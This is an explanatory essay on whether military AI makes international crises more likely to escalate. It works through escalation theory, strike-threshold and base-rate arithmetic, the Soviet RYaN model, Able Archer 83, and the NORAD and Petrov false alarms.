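# AI and Escalation in International Crises: Automated Threat Assessment and Human De-escalation

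## Crises, escalation and the argument about AI

An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a heightened risk of war and have limited time to act. Each government must judge whether the other is about to attack, usually from incomplete evidence such as radar tracks, satellite pictures, intercepted messages and troop movements. Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of that work. Some researchers argue that this makes crises more dangerous because the software may classify an adversary's activity as hostile, hurry the response and make force easier to use, leaving people unable to calm the crisis in time. Others think the same technology could give leaders a clearer picture and more time to study it. Both sides draw on theories of escalation that long predate the software, many of them from the early nuclear age.

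### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that the thresholds in a conflict exist in the minds of the participants, and that one side may not see a line that matters greatly to the other. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job. No one had fired cruise missiles in the conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took their use as a major escalation.

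Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it hopes to gain by it, as Germany did in 1917 when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long thought the trigger was the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Later research in Chinese records suggests that Beijing had drawn its line much further south, at the 38th parallel, so the threshold was hard to identify even in hindsight.

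Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, unwitting and accidental escalation need different remedies, which can work against each other. Threats may deter a deliberate act, but they don't prevent a step that the adversary does not recognise as escalation. Preventing that requires giving the adversary information, while preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and clear orders. RAND warns that measures to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, and that reassurance meant to prevent misunderstanding may tempt an enemy to push harder.

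When a government responds to an attack that never happened, the escalation does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Its leaders choose to escalate, but they act on a false report, and RAND notes that such a case resembles an accident in some ways. Much of the worry about AI concerns this mixed case. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues from history that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to doubt scenarios in which machines start a war by themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt those in which leaders give the order and are wrong about what they are responding to.

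The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, built his book *On Escalation* (1965) around one with 44 rungs, more than half of which involve some use of nuclear weapons. A simpler Cold War version runs from peacetime through shows of force, limited conventional war, full conventional war and limited nuclear war to an all-out exchange. The ladder is useful, but RAND finds two faults in it. It ranks acts that have no general order, such as shelling a city and using gas against troops. It also doesn't show that states can escalate without meaning to, since "you cannot fall up a ladder". RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

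A crisis can itself add to the pressure on states to escalate. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch security institute HCSS, observes that once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal of its own. It also points out that states can escalate by extending a conflict to new places or domains, as well as by intensifying it.

### Fear as a cause of war

Two states can end up on that slope even if both would rather stay off it. The classic explanation, from the political scientist Jervis (1978) in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose one government puts its bombers on alert so that nobody can catch them on the ground. Its neighbour cannot tell this from preparation for a raid, so it disperses its own missiles. Analysts in the first country then report the dispersal as a further sign of hostility.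 Each step was reasonable, but both countries are worse off. Jervis called such a process a spiral, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the spiral's rational foundation.

Jervis argues that the dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Technology affects both conditions, so a new technology could ease the problem or worsen it. Acemoglu and a co-author (2023) divide a state's uncertainty into mistrust (doubt about what the adversary wants or can do), misperception (a poor view of what it is doing) and misunderstanding (wrong beliefs about what it believes). Better sensors and software could reduce misperception but would leave plenty of room for mistrust.

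In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, another economist, Schelling (1980), took up the special case in which each side fears a surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

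Schelling tried to show that such fears feed on each other and grow between two rational players, but found that mostly they do not. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack by both 0. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not. If that chance is 0.2 for each, peace remains the best choice for both. If it rises above 0.5 for either side, both attack, without any gradual build-up in between.

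Nerves change the result, because one player's jumpiness frightens the other. An imperfect warning system also changes it, even if the people using it are calm. Such a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Without more money or a better design, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will therefore accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make the same adjustment. Schelling showed that both would do better if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because sensitivity depends partly on instructions that no outsider can inspect, such as how long an officer should wait to be sure. Software that classifies radar tracks must make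 the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

### The strike threshold

A simple calculation shows how sure a government must be that it will be attacked before striking first looks sensible. It is an illustration, and no government is known to decide this way.

Suppose that striking first costs a state L1, including the retaliation that follows, and that being struck first costs it the larger amount L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the other side will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × L2, while striking costs L1 whatever the other side had in mind. Striking looks better when

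p × L2 > L1, which is the same as p > L1/L2.

If striking first brings a loss of 60, and being attacked after waiting brings a loss of 100, the threshold for striking is a 0.6 probability of attack. A state that puts the probability at 0.5 should wait, since its expected loss is 50 from waiting and 60 from striking. At 0.7, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70, so the state should strike.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out a more general form and called the threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) also allows for peace turning out badly. Suppose waiting brings a loss of W even if no attack comes, perhaps because the state must accept a humiliating settlement. The expected loss from waiting is then p × L2 + (1 − p) × W, and the threshold becomes (L1 − W)/(L2 − W). If W is 20 and the other figures stay the same, the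 threshold is 40/80, or 0.5. A government that expects to lose from peace therefore needs less evidence of an attack before it prefers war.

The losses depend heavily on how well each side's weapons would survive a first strike. If an adversary's missiles are easy to destroy, L1 shrinks, because little retaliation would follow. At an L1 of 20 the threshold drops to 0.2, and Ellsberg feared that at low thresholds a state might find it rational to strike on the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system occasionally produces. If striking first would be as damaging as being struck, the threshold is 1 and even a certain attack gives no reason to strike first. Strategists speak of crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack.

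Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to station unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter a Soviet first strike, because the Soviet Union could destroy them at the start of a war it began. They would be useful mainly if the United States fired first. The likely result was a lower threshold for striking on both sides.

The model leaves out a great deal. Leaders do not know the costs, and their estimate of p may reflect little more than their mood. Subordinates sometimes act without orders. A state's own precautions change the probability that the other side will attack, as the security dilemma predicts. Some leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of p. Ellsberg claimed only that such a framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". The most serious omission for the argument about AI is time. The model offers two choices,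 strike or wait, but a real government can often check its estimate first. An estimate of 0.65 may fall to 0.05 after an hour of telephone calls, so a government that has an hour should use it to check.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

De-escalation means taking steps that lower the risk or level of violence, such as pausing, asking for clarification, signalling restraint or making a concession. The Cuban Missile Crisis included all of these, and its dates show how long they took.

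On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that American reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. An air strike was the leading option that day. He and his advisers argued in secret for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, on television on 22 October. The blockade did not take effect until 24 October, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to issue new orders. Soviet ships carrying arms stopped or turned back before the US Navy had to board them.

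The bargaining took four more days. On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The full text took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles, the type of weapon Ellsberg had warned about, from Turkey. On the same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without an order from Moscow, killing the pilot. American plans called for an air strike on the battery responsible, but Kennedy held it back. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace that day. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, repeated the promise not to invade and gave a private assurance that the Jupiters would go. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

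Kennedy used the time in fairly ordinary ways. He let a first impulse pass, chose a step the other side could answer without fighting, allowed for the possibility that Khrushchev had not ordered the downing of an aircraft, and made a concession in private. Most of this depended on nobody having to reply within the hour.

Slower is not always safer. Work on the missile sites continued throughout, so delay had a military disadvantage. The letter's twelve-hour delay was also dangerous, and the two governments set up a direct teletype link in 1963 to avoid a repetition. One crisis is not enough to establish how much time de-escalation needs, only how much these two governments used. In the last two days, many events occurred that neither leader had ordered.

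### Where AI comes in

Four military uses of AI are relevant here. Early-warning software detects missile launches or approaching aircraft in sensor data. Intelligence-analysis software sorts images, intercepts and reports, and flags what looks unusual. A decision-support system analyses information for a human commander or proposes actions, but does not carry them out. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

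Some research on these uses involves language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and propose actions in words. Researchers often test them in wargames, simulated conflicts in which people, software or both make decisions for the opposing sides.

In a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not cover the software leaders use to understand what is happening, or the conventional forces whose actions bring leaders to that decision. SIPRI stresses that nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If such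 a satellite came under an AI-assisted cyberattack, the country that owns it could think an adversary was trying to disarm it.

AI could also affect crisis stability without misreading anything. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a roundtable of security scholars, raises the possibility that AI-enabled surveillance, combined with autonomous systems and fast, precise weapons, could put mobile missiles and submarines at somewhat greater risk. In the model, this lowers L1 for the side with better surveillance and raises L2 for the other, so the threshold falls for both. The introduction also makes a case for optimism, arguing that AI that sifts data well could help leaders pick out the information that matters, and that surveillance from space can give them more time to understand a crisis. It is nonetheless pessimistic about the short to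 medium term.

### The argument in six premises

People who say that AI makes crises more dangerous often run several claims together. Separated out, they are these.

1. Machines read activity as more hostile than people would. Given the same evidence, software puts the probability of attack higher than competent human analysts do. It is not enough that the software makes mistakes; the mistakes have to lean towards hostility.
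2. People act on that reading. Commanders and leaders accept the machine's assessment even when other evidence should have raised doubt, a tendency known as automation bias. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a human's or better, goes by the name of algorithm aversion.
3. AI shortens the time for checking. Decision time, which is what remains for people to choose a response after warning, analysis and communication have used their share, gets smaller.
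4. Automated systems on both sides react to each other. One side's automatic response becomes the other side's evidence, and the exchange runs faster than people can interrupt it.
5. Autonomous weapons make force cheaper to use. With fewer of their own soldiers at risk, leaders resort to force where they would once have held back.
6. Signals of restraint get lost. A pause, a recalled patrol or a quiet offer does not register with the other side's software, or its leaders cannot tell whether a person meant it.

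The argument does not depend on all six. Making force easier to use could make war more likely even if every threat assessment were accurate. But interpreting an adversary's actions as hostile does harm only if people believe the interpretation or an automated system responds before they can object. If commanders habitually discount the software's assessments, its bias matters much less.

The premises also affect different parts of the strike threshold. A hostile reading raises the estimate p, and lost signals keep it from falling again. Cheaper force lowers L1, at least where the expected retaliation stays the same. Shorter decision time removes the option of checking first, which the formula omits.

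Arguments about AI in crises all compare it with unaided human judgment, which has a poor record. American officials misjudged China in 1950 without using any software. Evidence that an AI system misreads a crisis therefore does little to show whether it does worse than people until human analysts have tried the same task.

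## How a machine judges that an attack is coming

Warning software turns a sensor reading into an alert in several steps. An error at any step can make harmless activity look hostile, and the causes of error differ from step to step.

### From sensor to alert

Suppose a missile rises from a test range. A satellite detects the heat of its engine, and radar later picks up a moving object. The software can also take in written material, such as an intercepted order or a diplomat's account of a dinner. It reduces all this to indicators, features that tend to look different when an attack is coming. For a missile, these include speed and altitude. For slower preparations, they might include cancelled leave or extra fuel deliveries.

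A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, compares the indicators with earlier examples and produces a score, perhaps 0.9 for "ballistic missile". The system combines that score with results from other sensors and a prior estimate of how likely an attack was. If the combined score passes a threshold that someone chose in advance, an alert appears on an operator's screen.

The score of 0.9 applies only to the object, not to whether the people who launched it intended a test, a satellite launch or the first shot of a war. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

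Current American missile-warning systems detect and track objects, and human operators interpret the results. Much of the new work is also on detection. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Software planned by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit would come closer to judging intentions, because it would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

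Engineers can test a launch detector fairly well, because countries launch rockets often and somebody usually knows afterwards what each one was. Judgments about intentions are much harder to check, because governments rarely disclose that they decided against an attack.

### What an alarm is worth

A system might catch 99% of attacks and sound falsely on 2% of the occasions when no attack is coming. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all occasions on which an attack is coming. If attacks are rare enough, an attack is still unlikely even after the alarm sounds.

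Say that an attack is coming on 1 occasion in 1,000. Out of 100,000 occasions, 100 are attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and the system sounds on 2% of those, which makes 1,998 false alarms. The probability that an alarm means an attack is therefore

99 / (99 + 1,998) = 4.7%.

Now suppose a crisis has begun and analysts put the chance of attack at 1 in 20. Out of 100,000 such occasions, 5,000 are attacks and the system catches 4,950. It sounds falsely on 2% of the remaining 95,000, or 1,900 times. The same alarm now means

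4,950 / (4,950 + 1,900) = 72%.

The 72% estimate is above the 0.6 threshold at which striking first looked better than waiting in the earlier example, although the sensor is no better than before. The difference comes entirely from what the analysts believed before the alarm sounded. The estimate is right if they chose 1 in 20 because the adversary had become more dangerous, but if they chose it because they were frightened, the commander receives a precise-looking number that reflects their fear.

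A second sensor can change the answer again. Suppose it misses 5% of attacks, stays silent 98% of the time when there is none, and now reports nothing. It would have been silent in 5% of the 4,950 real attacks, or about 248, and in 98% of the 1,900 false alarms, or 1,862. The probability of attack falls to

248 / (248 + 1,862) = 12%.

A government that waits for the second reading goes from well above the threshold to far below it.

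All this assumes that the two sensors err independently. Suppose instead that both use the same processing software, and a flaw in it makes the second sensor give a false alarm half the times the first one gives a false alarm. Each sensor could still have a false-alarm rate of 2% overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. If both sounded in the crisis, an operator who assumed independence would calculate a 99% chance of attack, when the true figure would be 83%. Silence from the second sensor would also be weaker evidence against an attack, lowering the estimate only to 21%. If an adversary has blinded the second sensor by jamming it, its silence carries no information and the estimate should stay at 72%.

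### Why the errors may lean towards hostility

A shortage of real examples is one possible reason for the bias toward seeing hostility that the first premise requires. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, and large surprise attacks of any kind are rare. A program that learned only from the real record could answer "no attack" every time and almost always be right. Developers can correct for this by adding simulated attacks, but they may overcorrect. If attacks make up half of the training cases, the alarm in the example gets a score of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.02), or 98%, although on a quiet day the true figure is 4.7%. Statisticians can rescale such a score if they know the real base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attack. Simulated attacks also follow scenarios that the developers' own planners imagined.

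The alert threshold is a more reliable cause of hostile assessments. If missing an attack would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert someone whenever the probability of attack passes 1/51, or about 2%. Most alerts will then be false by design. Schelling saw the same incentive in the radar of his day. The estimate behind an alert may be entirely accurate, but problems start when the alert reaches a commander without the probability.

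One-sided collection has a similar effect. Armies that are not about to attack anyone also move troops, hold exercises and call in reservists, so officers who look only for signs of war will find some. Signs of peace, such as a defence minister on holiday or a trade delegation on its way, never enter the system. In the worked example, a sensor reporting nothing brought the estimate down from 72% to 12%, a correction that software cannot make if it receives only signs of war.

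Unfamiliar conditions can make a warning system less reliable by raising its error rates. SIPRI lists brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when conditions differ from those it learned from, among the technical limits of military AI. A crisis creates such conditions, with more aircraft in the air, more radio traffic and units in unusual places. If the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%, an alarm at the crisis base rate of 1 in 20 means a 34% chance of attack, but software that still uses the peacetime false-alarm rate will report 72%.

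Deception can cause a system to underestimate or overestimate a threat. SIPRI warns that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to attacks that corrupt them and cause critical errors in threat assessment. A state planning an attack will want to look peaceful, so its deception would lead the software to underestimate the threat. Overestimates are more likely if a weak state bluffs about its readiness, or if a third party wants two others to fight.

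Only low alert thresholds and one-sided data collection consistently bias the system towards judging an adversary hostile. The other causes make its output less reliable, and whether it overstates or understates the threat depends on choices made by the developers or the adversary.

### RYaN, a machine for detecting war

The Soviet Union tried to automate this kind of judgement more than forty years ago. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, wrote the fullest American account, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which stayed secret until 2015. According to this review, the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

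The model held 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it data. It fixed the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against that. The specialists thought their country would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and they regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the country's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports from the model.

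That score measures relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB's analysts inferred the danger of an attack from it by assuming that the United States might strike by surprise if it ever became decisively stronger. The score may have been a fair measure of strength. American analysts ran similar simulations and found that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. But the United States was not planning to attack, and the warning was false because the designers had assumed American intent instead of looking for evidence of it.

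The Board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. It also admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear and found no sign that any military plan depended on the score.

Alongside the model, the KGB ran a large effort, usually known as RYaN, to collect signs of an approaching attack. Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, reports that the KGB received money for 300 new positions for this work. The KGB's catalogue *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorts the signs into areas such as political and military activity, the work of intelligence services and civil defence. According to the historian Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), officers were to watch for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials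 abruptly leaving dinners, big blood drives, museums packing up their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

Nearly all of these signs have innocent explanations, and a program that adds them up carelessly can badly overestimate the risk of attack. If ten independent signs are each twice as likely before an attack as at other times, seeing all ten multiplies the odds of attack by 2^10, or 1,024. This raises a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to a probability of just over 50%. But if a single cause, such as a large exercise, produced all ten, they provide about as much evidence as one sign, and the probability is about 0.2%.

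The people who supplied the reports added their own bias. From February 1983, Moscow wanted a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new, which was sensible because an absence of signs is also evidence. But although the KGB officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was close, the station still sent alarming reports because Moscow demanded them. Software in Moscow could not have recovered the doubts the reports left out. According to Unredacted, East German records hint that even the security services running the programme worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over it.

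How much of this any computer processed is disputed. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Warsaw Pact officials agreed on its final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi, the East German security service, that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. A Stasi note (1984) on talks with KGB experts that August describes a new system for detecting preparations for a first strike, which fits a programme still under development.

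The American review's date of 1979 seems to contradict this. One account may describe a finished model of the balance of power, and the other a later, unfinished system for weighing indicators. If so, no computer could have judged NATO's preparations in November 1983.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, which mainly involves headquarters and their communications. In the script, a conventional war in Europe had already begun, and NATO escalated to nuclear strikes.

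The 1983 version had features that an anxious observer could have misread. NATO tried out new release procedures, and its forces moved on paper from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the wider series of exercises that autumn included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights. Participants also mistakenly referred to B-52 bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". Such an exercise is hard for any system of indicators to interpret because it deliberately imitates the preparations the indicators are meant to detect.

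Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw this and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board later wrote that the officers in charge had acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". It concluded that key Soviet leaders had come to fear a surprise attack, and that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

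Miles rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. He traces most of the evidence for it to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram warning of a possible attack, but nobody has found it. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear use, when anyone who feared a disguised attack would have been most worried. At its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic business. East German officers knew the scenario in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet General Staff had quickly accepted a duty officer's judgement that a satellite warning of incoming missiles was false.

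Two sources take a middle position. The National Security Archive (2018) finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the tension and the new missiles in Europe raised the risk of war by miscalculation. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* accepts that Moscow knew the exercise was routine but argues that the underlying fear was real.

Miles has the stronger case on the exercise itself. His evidence comes from the Soviet side, whose fears are in question, and the date the alert ended is hard to explain away. His evidence is not conclusive, since the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet officials may have had reasons to play down the danger. The evidence for a more general fear of American superiority is better, and it doesn't depend on Gordievsky's telegram.

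This makes the episode a weaker precedent for the argument about AI than it first appears. It shows an intelligence service demanding signs of war and receiving them, rather than a computer bringing two countries close to war. It also shows that Warsaw Pact officers did better when they had evidence about intentions, such as the script and the spy's report.

### Could software do better?

Some of the same history supports the case for using machines. In May 1984, American analysts interpreting the Soviet alert told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought this far too confident, given how little the analysts knew about Soviet decision-making. It said they had settled on a single explanation and explained away the facts that didn't fit. If the Board was right, the analysts erred on the side of reassurance. Miles thinks the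 analysts were right. Decades later, experts with access to archives on both sides still cannot agree on the correct reading of November 1983, so it is unclear how developers of warning software should label it in their training data.

The Board wanted analysts to set out each plausible interpretation with its rough probability and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Soviet behaviour might have been propaganda, a by-product of a power struggle in the Kremlin, or the result of real fear. Analysts in 1984 could reasonably have judged real fear the least likely explanation and still the most dangerous to dismiss. People under pressure find it hard to keep considering several explanations, but software could print such a list every hour with the base rate beside it.

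An automated system can also draw on more sources than a shift of analysts can read. Agahi describes systems that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot unusual patterns that point to a faulty sensor. In the worked example, a second sensor lowered the estimated probability of an attack more than extra time for calm reflection would have. The benefit depends on the new sources being independent of the old ones.

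Stating uncertainty helps only if the stated probabilities are accurate, meaning that attacks follow about 70% of the warnings marked 70%. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three language models on 350 reports about cyber threats. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, and giving them examples or further training only partly helped. Those models are well behind today's, and reading reports about hackers differs from missile warning. Still, the paper attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of labelled examples, and examples of imminent war are even scarcer.

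Software feels no fear, which is an advantage over a nervous officer. But RYaN shows that its designers' fear can still affect its warnings, through the indicators they choose, the base rate they assume and the threshold they set for an alert. Engineers can at least find, test and change these settings, which they cannot do with an officer's fear.

To test whether software or people lean further towards hostility, researchers could give both the same files of ambiguous activity from past episodes, ask each for the probability of attack, and score the answers against what happened. No published experiment of this kind has come to light, although armed forces may have run some in secret. The nearest study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate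 the same teams. It compared their responses to the crisis, so it doesn't show whether either would have judged an attack more likely from the same evidence. It is plausible that systems with low alert thresholds or one-sided inputs rate activity as more hostile than competent analysts do, but the claim is so far untested for machines in general.

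## Past false alarms and misidentifications

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from real incidents in which equipment and its operators both classified the same activity. For six of these incidents, inquiries or other records are detailed enough to compare the equipment's output with the operators' judgments. Officers in the missile-warning cases could check other sensors and could not launch anything themselves, while crews in the air-defence cases had a missile ready and at most a few minutes to decide.

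### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile raid. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

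The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live system. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow passed into the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion.

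*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of declassified White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the other command posts noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites showed no launches. Both the radars and the satellites were working normally.

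According to Brown, a conference of senior officers dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time between the data first appearing and NORAD assessing that no attack was under way as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was writing much closer to the event, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

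The false attacks of the following June were less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and the count soon reached 200. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines so the bombers could escape if the attack was real. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screens also began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed.

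*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that during one false alert every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. The alert still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the procedures for such a conference included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for launch. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

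A faulty circuit worth 46 cents caused the false alarm. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. According to *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff never saw the false figures. The fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Programmers had installed a safeguard to catch the error, but bomber crews still started their engines again.

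One well-known story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, recalled hearing that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a 3 a.m. call reporting a Soviet attack. In a second call, the reported number of missiles rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits a 3 a.m. call better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski may still have been preparing to wake the president after the duty officers had begun to doubt their screens.

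Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, arguing that the people in the system had judged the data correctly. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are compatible, because nobody came near to ordering a launch, but the bomber crews moved before anyone had checked the data. The duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of attack. Later in June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them, according to a command history released through the National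 Security Archive.

### Petrov's five missiles

Six weeks before Able Archer, the duty officer who received a false satellite warning had less information to compare. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then four more. The satellites were meant to extend Soviet warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, and Petrov had only part of that time.

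Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the sensor had picked up sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. The reflection would have looked as bright as a missile's exhaust. This is a reconstruction, but the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a different viewing angle as a backup the following year, which is consistent with this explanation.

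Petrov doubted the warning partly because he had learned to expect an all-out American attack, and five missiles seemed far too few. He also did not completely trust the new system, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, reports that he spent most of his working time fine-tuning the system's software, which had entered service before it was fully ready. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) adds that he checked for visual confirmation of a launch before reporting the alarm as false. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

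These were good reasons, but the one about numbers depended on an assumption about American plans. That reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the false attack looked as large as a real one might have been. The error came to light then because satellites and radars detected no missiles.

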